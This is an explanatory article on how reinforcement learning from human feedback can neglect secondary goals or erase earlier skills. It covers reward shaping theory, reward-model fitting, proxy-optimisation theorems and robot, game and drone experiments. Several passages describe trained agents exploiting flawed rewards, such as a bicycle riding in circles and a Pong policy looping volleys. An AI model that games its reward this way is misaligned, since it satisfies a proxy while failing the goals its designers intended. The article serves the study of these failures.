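# Secondary objective neglect and skill forgetting in learning from human feedback

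## Hand-written rewards, learned rewards and the two failures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on a reward that a model has learned from people's judgments. In the older approach, engineers write the reward themselves. Researchers have reported two failures with learned rewards. The trained system may do its main job well but fall short on secondary goals, such as energy use or factual accuracy, or it may lose skills it had before training. People often confuse the two because both result in a lower score than hoped for.

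An engineer who wants a walking robot to move fast and spare its motors can write a formula that rewards speed and penalises motor effort. Alternatively, the engineer can show people pairs of short videos of the robot, ask which one looks better, and fit a model that predicts their answers. But the videos barely show motor effort, so the model may not learn to penalise it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) already met this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which popularised RLHF in its present form. The standard simulated robot tasks they borrowed penalise large torques (the twisting forces at the joints), and they deleted that penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torque.

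### Policies, rewards and weights

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in steps. At each step the robot is in some state s (its joint angles, its speed), takes an action a, lands in a new state s′ and receives a number r, the reward. The rule that picks the action is the policy, usually written π. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total reward, in which each later step counts a little less than the one before:

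r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number such as 0.99. A goal that doesn't affect the discounted sum of rewards doesn't affect training, even if the designers care about it.

A shaped reward is a hand-written reward made of several weighted terms:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The robot's reward can be as simple as speed minus w times motor effort. Suppose one gait reaches 3.0 metres per second at an effort of 8 units, and another reaches 2.8 at an effort of 3. The slower gait scores higher when w = 0.1, by 2.5 to 2.2, but the faster one scores higher when w = 0.02, by 2.84 to 2.74. The ranking switches at w = 0.04, and the mathematics doesn't determine which side of that value is right. Choosing w means deciding how much speed a unit of motor effort is worth, and engineers mostly do it by trial and error.

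Real rewards have more terms. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run. They gave a weight of 10 to matching the commanded speed, 5 to matching the commanded turning rate, and −0.0001 to the sum of squared torques. Further terms penalised jerky movement and joints near their limits, and a fall incurred a penalty of 100. The weights can't be compared directly because the terms have different units. The speed term is at most 10 per step, while ten leg joints at 30 newton-metres each would give a sum of squares of 9,000 and so a penalty of 0.9, which is enough to matter when two gaits are about equally fast.

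### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Engineers add some reward terms to protect a lesser goal, as the torque penalty does. They add others only to speed up learning, by rewarding progress towards a goal the system would otherwise reach too rarely to learn from. Terms of the second kind can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can score more by repeating this for ever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards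 a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Then add to each step's reward the discounted change in potential:

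F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example (where γ = 1), if the potential rises by 3 with each state nearer the goal, a move forward still nets 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. The round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did without a bonus.

The general argument is short. Write out the discounted sum of the added terms along any path:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

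The intermediate terms cancel. The remainder depends only on the starting state, which no policy can change, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen's slides show the same result one state at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best total obtainable after taking action a in state s. The added term changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action is still the best. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy rank highest.

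The theorem, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates it, applies to tasks that run forever or end in a state the system cannot leave. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps, a term containing the final state's potential is left after the others cancel, and a policy can influence that term. The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but many current methods revise their guidance as they go. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the added term made learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 there while keeping 0.99 for the rest of training, which technically gives up the guarantee.

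*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a common family of learning methods, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as using Φ as the learner's first guess at the value of each state. The potential therefore affects where learning starts and how fast it goes, but not what the learner ends up learning.

Potential-based shaping is therefore the wrong tool for getting a robot to spare its motors. Suppose a designer set Φ to the charge left in the robot's battery. Every step that drained the battery would bring a penalty, but under the theorem's conditions the best policy would be the same as without the penalty. A secondary objective needs an ordinary penalty, whose total differs between policies and so can change which policy is best.

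Jeon and colleagues rewarded a humanoid robot for holding its body 0.60 metres above the ground, using an ordinary reward term in one version and a potential-based term in another. While running, the robot held its body at an average height of 0.596 metres with the ordinary term and 0.639 metres with the potential-based one. The ordinary term had a stronger effect, but when they raised the weights of such terms, up to ten times the tuned value, the policies satisfied the shaping terms at the expense of running. The potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the weight. Hand-written terms for secondary goals are therefore effective, but a poorly chosen weight can make the policy sacrifice the main goal to a minor one.

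### Learning the reward from choices

Many goals are too hard to specify with a hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute success from a robot's sensor readings. But people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, and RLHF relies on that ability.

Reward learning begins with a person comparing two samples of the current policy's behaviour. In the robot experiments, these were video clips one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that can't be compared are discarded.

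Next comes a reward model, a network that assigns a predicted reward r̂ to each step. Write R̂(A) for the sum of r̂ over clip A. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests, turns these sums into a probability that the person chooses A over B:

P(A beats B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons.

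Fitting the reward model means choosing r̂ so that these probabilities match the recorded choices. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all pairs:

loss = −Σ [ μ(A) log P(A beats B) + μ(B) log P(B beats A) ]

Here μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. If the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 73 per cent, the loss on that pair is 0.31, compared with 1.31 if it gave 27 per cent. Training lowers the total by raising the predicted reward of chosen clips relative to rejected ones.

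This procedure has no explicit weights. The importance of a secondary objective has to be inferred from how often people give up some of the main objective to get more of the secondary one. If two gaits look alike on video and differ only in torque, people's choices between them give no information about how much torque should matter. An engineer can add a hand-written torque penalty to the learned reward, but then someone must again choose a weight.

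The choices also don't determine a single reward function. Adding the same constant to both R̂(A) and R̂(B) leaves every prediction unchanged, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Two reward functions can differ by far more than a constant and still favour the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to characterise the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies. Comparing the values of a learned reward and a hand-written one is therefore of little use, and one has to train a policy on each and compare what the policies do.

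In the last stage, the policy is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r̂ in place of a hand-written reward. In the robot experiments, all the stages ran at the same time. The policy produced new clips, people compared them, and the reward model kept changing while the policy trained on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the same cycle for language models, where the policy picks words and people compare whole answers.

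A language model differs from a fresh robot policy in one way that matters here. It starts out with a great deal to lose. Before RLHF it has already learned from vast amounts of text, and usually it has also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers that people wrote or chose in advance. Developers therefore commonly add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy π is trained to maximise the average of

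r̂(x, y) − β [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

where π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage, and π(y | x) is the probability of giving answer y to prompt x. The average of the bracket over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, the bracket comes to 0.69 for that answer, and with β = 0.1 the charge is 0.07. A large β keeps the model close to where it began and limits how much it can gain from the reward model. A small β does the reverse. The average covers only the prompts in the training set, so the penalty gives no direct protection to skills that those prompts never call on.

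Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. If π is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, the reward of an answer y to a prompt x equals β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the prompt term and gives the DPO loss.

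### Neglect and forgetting

Neglect is a policy's shortfall on a secondary objective, compared with a stated baseline, when the policy passes some threshold on the main objective. The baseline is a second policy that learned from a different reward, ideally from the same starting point and with a similar amount of training. If S is the score on the secondary objective, the amount of neglect is S(baseline) − S(policy). A robot that wastes energy but also cannot walk doesn't show neglect, because it has failed to learn the main objective.

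Forgetting is a model's loss of an ability over the course of training, and it can happen even when there is only one reward. Researchers measure it by giving the model the same test before and after the new training and subtracting the later score from the earlier one. A sharp loss is usually called catastrophic forgetting. A lower score does not prove that the ability is gone. The ability may be suppressed, meaning that it no longer shows under ordinary prompts but can be brought back without retraining.

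The invented scores below show how either failure can occur without the other. All the policies start from the same walking robot, which could already climb stairs, and are then trained for speed. Higher is better in every column.

| Policy | Speed (main objective) | Motor economy (secondary objective) | Stair climbing (earlier skill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 40 | 55 | 80 |
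| Baseline, hand-written reward | 90 | 85 | 79 |
| Policy A, learned reward | 91 | 60 | 80 |
| Policy B, learned reward | 90 | 86 | 35 |

Policy A neglects motor economy, scoring 25 points below the baseline, but has forgotten nothing. Its economy rose from 55 to 60 during training, much less than it did under the hand-written reward, so a before-and-after test alone would not reveal the neglect. Policy B matches the baseline on speed and economy, so comparing only those two measures would not reveal that it has lost most of its ability to climb stairs.

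The remedies differ too. Policy A needs a reward that accounts for motor effort. Policy B may have had a good reward for everything in its new task, but it needs something that protects old skills, such as practice on stairs during the new training. The same distinction applies to language models. When a model's scores on general tests fall after training on human preferences, as OpenAI reported for some tests of its InstructGPT models in 2022, the drop is called an alignment tax. It is measured by comparing the model before and after that training, so it doesn't show whether a hand-written reward would have done better.

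### Which scoreboard

All of these comparisons depend on who scores the policies and what measure they use. Suppose a researcher rates the policies in the table by a single total that weights speed at 90% and motor economy at 10%. The baseline gets 89.5 and Policy A gets 87.9. The 25-point gap in motor economy has shrunk to 1.6 points overall, which most readers would call a tie. With equal weights, the same two policies get 87.5 and 75.5, and Policy A looks plainly worse.

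An evaluation metric can also omit the secondary objective. Christiano and colleagues scored their robots on the tasks' "true rewards" after removing the torque penalties. This was a fair test of whether human choices can replace a formula for the visible part of the task. It could not have detected wasted motor effort, because neither the training nor the score measured it. Scoring with the full hand-written reward has its own bias. It favors a policy trained on that same formula over one trained on human choices, which is scored on terms that the raters were never shown.

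Even a detailed hand-written score misses some flaws. Jeon and colleagues scored all their humanoids on the same basic reward terms, leaving out the extra shaping rewards so that their size would not distort the result. Robots trained on the basic terms alone scored slightly higher than those trained with ordinary shaping terms added, but they tended to run with their legs turned inward. They probably learned this stance because it kept them from falling early in training, and it appeared to hurt them in fast turns. A person rating videos of the robots might well have noticed the awkward stance.

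## Theory of how a learned reward loses a secondary goal

A reward model learns only from raters' choices, so the learned reward can leave out a secondary goal that rarely changes a choice. This can happen in four ways.

If raters can't see what the goal depends on, such as torque in a video, more labels don't help. The reward model may still learn to penalise something visible that correlates with torque, such as jerky movement, instead of torque itself.

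Raters may use the secondary goal only to break ties. Suppose the robots' speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres per second, and raters look at economy only when two speeds are within 0.1 of each other. Economy alone then decides just under 10 per cent of comparisons, and the rest contain no information about it. A reward that adds speed to a fixed multiple of economy can't reproduce that pattern, so fitting one gives a compromise between the two kinds of comparison.

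Raters may also weigh economy every time, but so lightly that it rarely changes their choice. More labels do help in this case.

Lastly, the clips may not reveal how the secondary goal affects people's choices. The robots in the training data may all be equally economical, or economy may change only in step with speed, so that a choice for the faster robot could reflect either goal. Fixing this requires clips in which economy varies independently of speed.

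### High accuracy with a goal left out

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out choices it predicts correctly. A short calculation shows how little that number can reveal. For a pair of clips, let x be the difference in speed and y the difference in economy, scaled so that both have the same spread. A perfectly consistent rater picks the first clip when

x + wy > 0

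where w is the relative weight of economy. A model that leaves economy out predicts the first clip whenever x > 0.

Plot each pair as a point (x, y). If the two differences are independent and follow bell curves, the cloud of points looks the same from every direction. The line x + wy = 0 separates the rater's choices, and the line x = 0 separates the model's predictions. The two lines cross at an angle of arctan(w), and the model is wrong only in the two wedges between them. Those wedges cover 2 arctan(w) of the full turn of 2π, so

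share of wrong predictions = arctan(w)/π

With w = 0.2 this comes to 6.3 per cent. A model that ignores economy altogether is right 93.7 per cent of the time. Even at w = 0.5 it is wrong on only 14.8 per cent of pairs. (Other distributions with the same spread give somewhat different figures.)

Real labels contain mistakes, which make the gap harder to notice. If raters answer 10 per cent of comparisons at random, a perfect model reaches 95 per cent accuracy and the model without economy reaches 89.3 per cent. A developer who doesn't know that 95 per cent is the maximum has little reason to suspect that a goal is missing.

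The errors cluster among pairs that are nearly equal in speed. On pairs matched for speed, the model's predictions are no better than chance. A test set built from such pairs would reveal the omission, which is hard to see in a random sample.

With enough varied labels, standard fitting would find the secondary goal's weight, but the number needed can be large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.2 in total reward raises the chance of choosing the higher-reward option from 50 per cent to 55. Distinguishing 55 per cent from 50 at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons at that gap.

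### When the clips don't separate two goals

Accuracy also depends on which behaviour the clips contain, and training the policy changes the behaviour. Suppose a robot can run at any effort e from 0 to 5. Its speed equals e, and the wear on its motors is 0.2e². The true reward is speed minus wear:

r = e − 0.2e²

| Effort | Score under "faster is better" | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
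| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Early in training the robot is clumsy, and every clip shows an effort e below 2. In that range the true reward rises with effort, so the rule "faster is better" correctly predicts every choice a consistent rater makes. A policy trained on this rule then goes to e = 5, where the true reward is 0, the same as for standing still. At e = 2.5 the true reward would have been 1.25.

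Less consistent raters would reveal more through their choices. Under Bradley–Terry, they choose effort 1 over effort 0 about 69 per cent of the time, but effort 2 over effort 1 only 60 per cent of the time. This weaker preference indicates that extra speed is worth less and less. A reward model with the right mathematical form could extend that curve and predict the peak at 2.5, but it would have to fit the strength of the preferences closely and extrapolate correctly beyond its data.

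Comparing new clips throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did, is safer because it can correct a reward that the early clips left ambiguous. Once the robot reaches e = 4, a rater who can see the wear will prefer a clip at e = 2, and that one choice contradicts "faster is better". If raters can't see the wear, the new comparisons can't correct the reward.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

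In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about rewards that omit some of what people value. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A shared constraint limits how high the attributes can be together, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the system a proxy for what people want, which increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. The system then increases the proxy towards its highest attainable value.

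If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

That outcome need not be bad, since an attribute's floor may be acceptable. To guarantee that true utility eventually falls below any given level, the theorem needs two more conditions. At least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor, and moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the second condition requires the set of feasible states with at least a given utility to be compact. This holds, for instance, when utility and resource use both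 add up attribute by attribute, each extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. It fails if people would willingly keep giving up economy for speed without limit.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system judged on ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, utility is 16. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement first raises utility to 20, where all four are at 5. Utility then falls to 14.1, where diversity and well-being are at zero, while the proxy keeps rising. The final loss is modest here because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing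 them.

The theorem applies to RLHF only if the reward model ignores an attribute completely. But a reward model takes in whole clips or answers, and it may well give a secondary goal some weight. In the recommender example, a proxy that gives diversity and well-being half their proper weight leads to a utility of 19.0, one point below the best, while leaving them out lowers utility by 5.9 points. Underrating a goal can therefore do far less damage than omitting it, and the theorem doesn't cover underrating.

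A learned reward that gives some weight to every goal can still lead a system to neglect one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a system passes through an intermediate state on the way to a highly rewarded goal. After reaching the goal, it has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, staying there forever earns more per step than going on to the goal. The proxy still rewards the goal, but it also rewards a means as if it were an end. Raters could do the same by preferring clips that merely look promising.

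The premise that goals compete for shared resources holds only once improving one goal requires giving up some of the other. Before that point, a clumsy robot that stops flailing gets faster and uses less energy, so a reward for speed alone improves both. Neglect may then be visible only in comparison with a baseline that learned to save more energy. Some secondary goals never compete with the main one. For example, a robot that falls over loses speed, so a reward for speed already protects its balance.

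Real training runs stop optimising at some point, and in language models the KL penalty also limits how far they optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that limiting optimisation power is an established proposal for handling bad objectives. The robot with worn motors would do best if training stopped at e = 2.5, but it is difficult to know when to stop because the score under "faster is better" rises just as steadily after that point as before it. Researchers have since measured such curves in language models.

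### Remedies for an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways out, and both give up the idea of running a fixed proxy and leaving the system alone.

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the proxy doesn't mention. If diversity and well-being stay where they were, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. The authors concede that this is hard to build, since the system would have to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. The KL penalty resembles this remedy only loosely, because it also discourages wanted changes, and a small change in behaviour can still badly harm one attribute.

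The other solution is to keep revising the proxy. In the worst case this fails, because the system might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, and the safest policy is then to switch it off immediately. The solution therefore assumes an efficient system, which sacrifices an unmentioned attribute only to gain something the proxy rewards. The designer can then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resource. Near the current state, every gain in that proxy is a real gain in utility. The designer updates the proxy when the sensitivities change, so the system must move slowly enough for people to keep up.

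In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designer should reward revenue and engagement. Once all four reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the designer should stop. If the two remedies are combined, so that the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

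RLHF with fresh comparisons roughly implements the second remedy. The mathematics assumes a designer who knows the sensitivity of every attribute, but a rater watching videos doesn't know when torque has become the most urgent thing to fix.

### Pooling labels from raters with different criteria

The discussion so far has assumed one rater with one set of priorities. In practice, developers pool choices from many people, some of whom may judge speed while others judge economy. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made the choice or which criterion they used.

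Given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, standard fitting provably ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats another. The ranking therefore depends on how often an option wins, regardless of the size of each win.

Suppose 80 per cent of raters look only at speed and 20 per cent only at economy. The Borda count of a gait is then 0.8 times its percentile rank in speed plus 0.2 times its percentile rank in economy. A gait at the 90th percentile for speed and the bottom for economy scores 0.72, more than the 0.66 scored by a gait at the 60th percentile for speed and the 90th for economy. Economy still affects the score, but ranking last in it lowers a gait's score by at most 0.2, whether the gait wastes a little energy or burns out the motors.

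The paper's example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from the information and 20 per cent gain 10. Including it is worth 1.2 points on average, but answers that include it lose 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour answers without it.

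Siththaranjan and colleagues also constructed a case in which the learned ranking is wrong even though the majority picks the option with the higher average utility in every pair, so outvoted minorities are not the only cause of the mismatch. More generally, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Standard fitting does get the ranking right when the hidden context acts like ordinary noise of the same kind on every option. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage, since a few people with extreme wishes could otherwise dominate.

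The researchers tested the idea on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, in which raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data. Each model then scored a safe answer and a harmful answer to prompts written to trick chatbots. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of cases, and the one trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7 per cent. The combined model did so in 25.1 per cent, which suggests that pooling the data preserved some of the preference for harmless answers but weakened it.

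Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement in the data. Judging answers by the low end of that range reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Predicting a range without judging answers by its low end did not help, with rates of harmful choices of 30.5 and 32.1 per cent. These figures apply only to the reward models' choices, as the researchers didn't use the models to train chatbots.

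### Which objectives comparisons can identify

Even a single careful rater's choice between two clips reflects only the overall balance of speed and economy. It leaves the separate rewards undetermined, and a designer may want to recover them, for example to give economy more weight later. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, asked how much more a designer could learn if raters had four possible answers: the first clip is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared because each is better in some respect. Christiano and colleagues discarded answers of the last kind.

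In their model, each answer has a score, and the probabilities follow from the scores much as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Let S be the sum of the differences between two clips over all objectives, each already scaled by its importance to the rater. Let D measure how unevenly those differences are spread around their average. The four scores are

- first better: S/2
- second better: −S/2
- equally good: α
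- can't be compared: γD + β

where α, β and γ describe the rater's habits. A clip that gains 3 on speed and loses 1 on economy has S = 2 and a large D, so the rater often declines to choose.

The labels depend on the objectives only through S and D, and that limits what anyone can infer. With enough varied data, S is fully determined. With two objectives, a designer can also recover the individual rewards, apart from which one is which and how strongly they conflict. (Doubling D and halving γ makes no difference to the labels.)

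Three objectives already allow infinitely many solutions. For example, suppose one clip is better than its alternative by 3 on speed and level on economy and smoothness, while another is worse by 1 on speed and better by 2 on each of the others. Both sets of differences have a sum of 3 and the same spread, so raters would label them identically. One fixed transformation turns the first description into the second and also gives every other pair in the data a new description with the same sum and spread, so no number of comparisons can determine which descriptions are correct.

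This ambiguity doesn't by itself cause neglect, because a policy that maximises the recovered sum is also best for the rater's own balance of goals. But the designer can't isolate one objective to check or strengthen it. The positive results also assume that the designer knows the number of objectives and has a list of measurable features from which each objective is a weighted sum. With ten features, the data must contain at least 55 distinct feature differences. If torque never varies in the clips, the data fail this condition however many labels there are.

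In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) supply the missing information by giving the rater stated weights with each comparison, such as 70 per cent for speed and 30 per cent for economy. They prove that such answers can lead to policies across the whole Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without losing on another. The rater has to be able to judge by weights that may not be their own.

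### Limits that hand-written rewards share

The omitted-attribute theorem holds regardless of where the proxy came from. The robot goes to e = 5 whether its reward is an engineer's "maximise speed" or a model trained on early clips. The same applies to a reward that treats a means as an end. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing rewards to writing contracts, which always leave things out, and urges researchers to treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely as poor engineering.

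By contrast, the results about accuracy, pooled labels and identifiability concern learning from choices. An engineer who remembers to penalise torque can use the simulator's torque readings, even though no rater can see torque, and can read off the penalty's weight afterwards.

Neither kind of reward can capture every goal, because some goals don't fit into a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences a reward can express when a system maximises its expected total. One requirement is independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and a third option C must be better than a coin toss between B and C. Goals that include a limit can break this rule. Suppose a robot should run as fast as possible while keeping its average effort at 5 or below. Gait A has speed 2 and effort 5, and gait B has speed 3 and effort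 8, so A is better because B exceeds the limit. If a coin toss decides between using the gait and standing still, A averages speed 1 and effort 2.5, while B averages speed 1.5 and effort 4. Both are now within the limit and B is faster, so the preference reverses and violates independence.

A strict tie-break violates a different requirement, continuity. If economy matters only between equally fast gaits, even the smallest risk of a slower run outweighs any saving in energy, and no probability makes the two balance. A reward with a small weight on economy can imitate this rule when there are only a few possible speeds with clear gaps between them, but it can't match it on every gamble.

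A designer can instead keep the goals separate during training. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, trains language models to maximise a primary objective while keeping secondary objectives above adjustable thresholds. The designer sets a minimum level for each secondary goal rather than choosing its weight relative to the main one. The method still has to score every secondary goal, so it cannot protect a goal that nobody has measured.

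## Games and robots: learned rewards compared with shaped rewards

Video games and simulated robots usually come with a hand-written reward formula, so researchers can train one policy on that formula and another on comparisons between clips, then score both with the formula. These experiments are the most direct comparison of learned and shaped rewards, but the score doesn't measure anything the formula leaves out.

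A policy trained on human choices can score below one trained on the formula for two reasons. A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much or at what moment, so it carries less information than the formula's numbers. People may also want something that the formula doesn't reward. Researchers separate these causes with synthetic labels, which a program generates by adding up the formula's reward over each clip and picking the clip with the higher total. If a policy trained on synthetic labels scores lower than one trained directly on the formula, the labels have lost information. If human labels give a different result from the same number of synthetic ones, the cause is a difference in judgment or human error.

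### What gets lost in the labels

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks, with robots including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged ant. They trained policies on each task's reward formula and on rewards learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels or from 700 human labels. Raters needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 700 labels took an hour or less. With 700 labels, the learned rewards nearly matched the formula on every task, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the learned rewards did slightly better than the formula.

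That last result seems odd, because synthetic labels contain only information already in the formula. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives credit to any behaviour that high reward usually follows. A hopper might then earn reward as soon as it crouches to jump, instead of only when it moves forward. Like a good shaping bonus, this makes the task easier to learn without changing its goal.

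Seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the policies matched or nearly matched the reward formula's results in BeamRider and Pong. They approached those results more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached them in Space Invaders and Breakout.

The timing of the labels also matters. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the synthetic labels at the start of training, when the policy still played badly, and the reward model captured only part of the formula. In Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so it could repeat the same volley endlessly. The reward model probably failed to learn the value of scoring because beginners lose many points and win few. As in the speed-and-effort example, the labels were all correct, and the problem was which clips they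 covered.

A drone study from the University of Zurich illustrates how hard such losses can be to measure. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, which they revised in 2026 as *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly powerloops, which are repeated vertical circles. Their shaped reward has three parts:

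r = 0.5 × (speed along the circle) − 3 × (distance from the circle's plane) − (penalty for jittery commands)

The reward counts speed only up to a maximum. Drifting one metre out of the plane lowers the reward as much as 6 metres per second of speed along the circle raises it. To protect the hardware, the jitter penalty subtracts a weight times |c| + c², where c is the rapidly changing part of each command. The weight is 0.008 for turning rates and 0.0001 for thrust.

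Merk and colleagues then trained policies on 1,000 synthetic labels with two methods. Preference PPO is an existing method that uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Their own method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), trains five reward models and treats the disagreement between them as uncertainty. If m₁ and m₂ are the average predicted totals for two clips, and s₁ and s₂ are the uncertainties, REC sets

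P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. When the averages differ by 1, the probability is 92 per cent if both uncertainties are 0.5, but only 64 per cent if both are 2. REC also pays the policy a bonus for visiting states on which the models disagree. Before each round of retraining, it resets the model that did worst on the newest labels.

| Training signal | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of the shaped reward's score |
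|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 100% |
| REC, synthetic labels | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 88.4% |
| Preference PPO, synthetic labels | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 55.2% |

Each score is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. REC's shortfall of 50 points is much smaller than the spread between runs of the same method. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 120 points. Preference PPO's shortfall of 193.5 points is about as large as the spread, or 1.4 standard errors. So neither result establishes a loss, and 88.4 per cent is not a dependable estimate of how much learning from labels lowers the score. According to the 2025 version of the paper, high variance prevented a demonstration of statistical significance across all conditions. Many of the drones never got past an initial half-flip.

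The same methods gave clearer results on an easier task, making a simulated robot walk. The robot scored 930.7 ± 12.0 with the hand-written reward, 815.1 ± 43.3 with REC and 719.0 ± 9.3 with Preference PPO. These gaps are much larger than the spread. Learning the reward from 1,000 synthetic labels lowered the score by 12 per cent with REC and 23 per cent with Preference PPO.

None of these drone and walker scores involves a human choice. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared rewards from the formula, synthetic labels and crowd workers. About 100 people with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning labelled 2,000 pairs of clips for most tasks. Yuan and colleagues gave them five worked examples per task and discarded labels from raters who did badly on expert-labelled pairs. In a trial on one driving task, these measures raised agreement with experts to 98 per cent.

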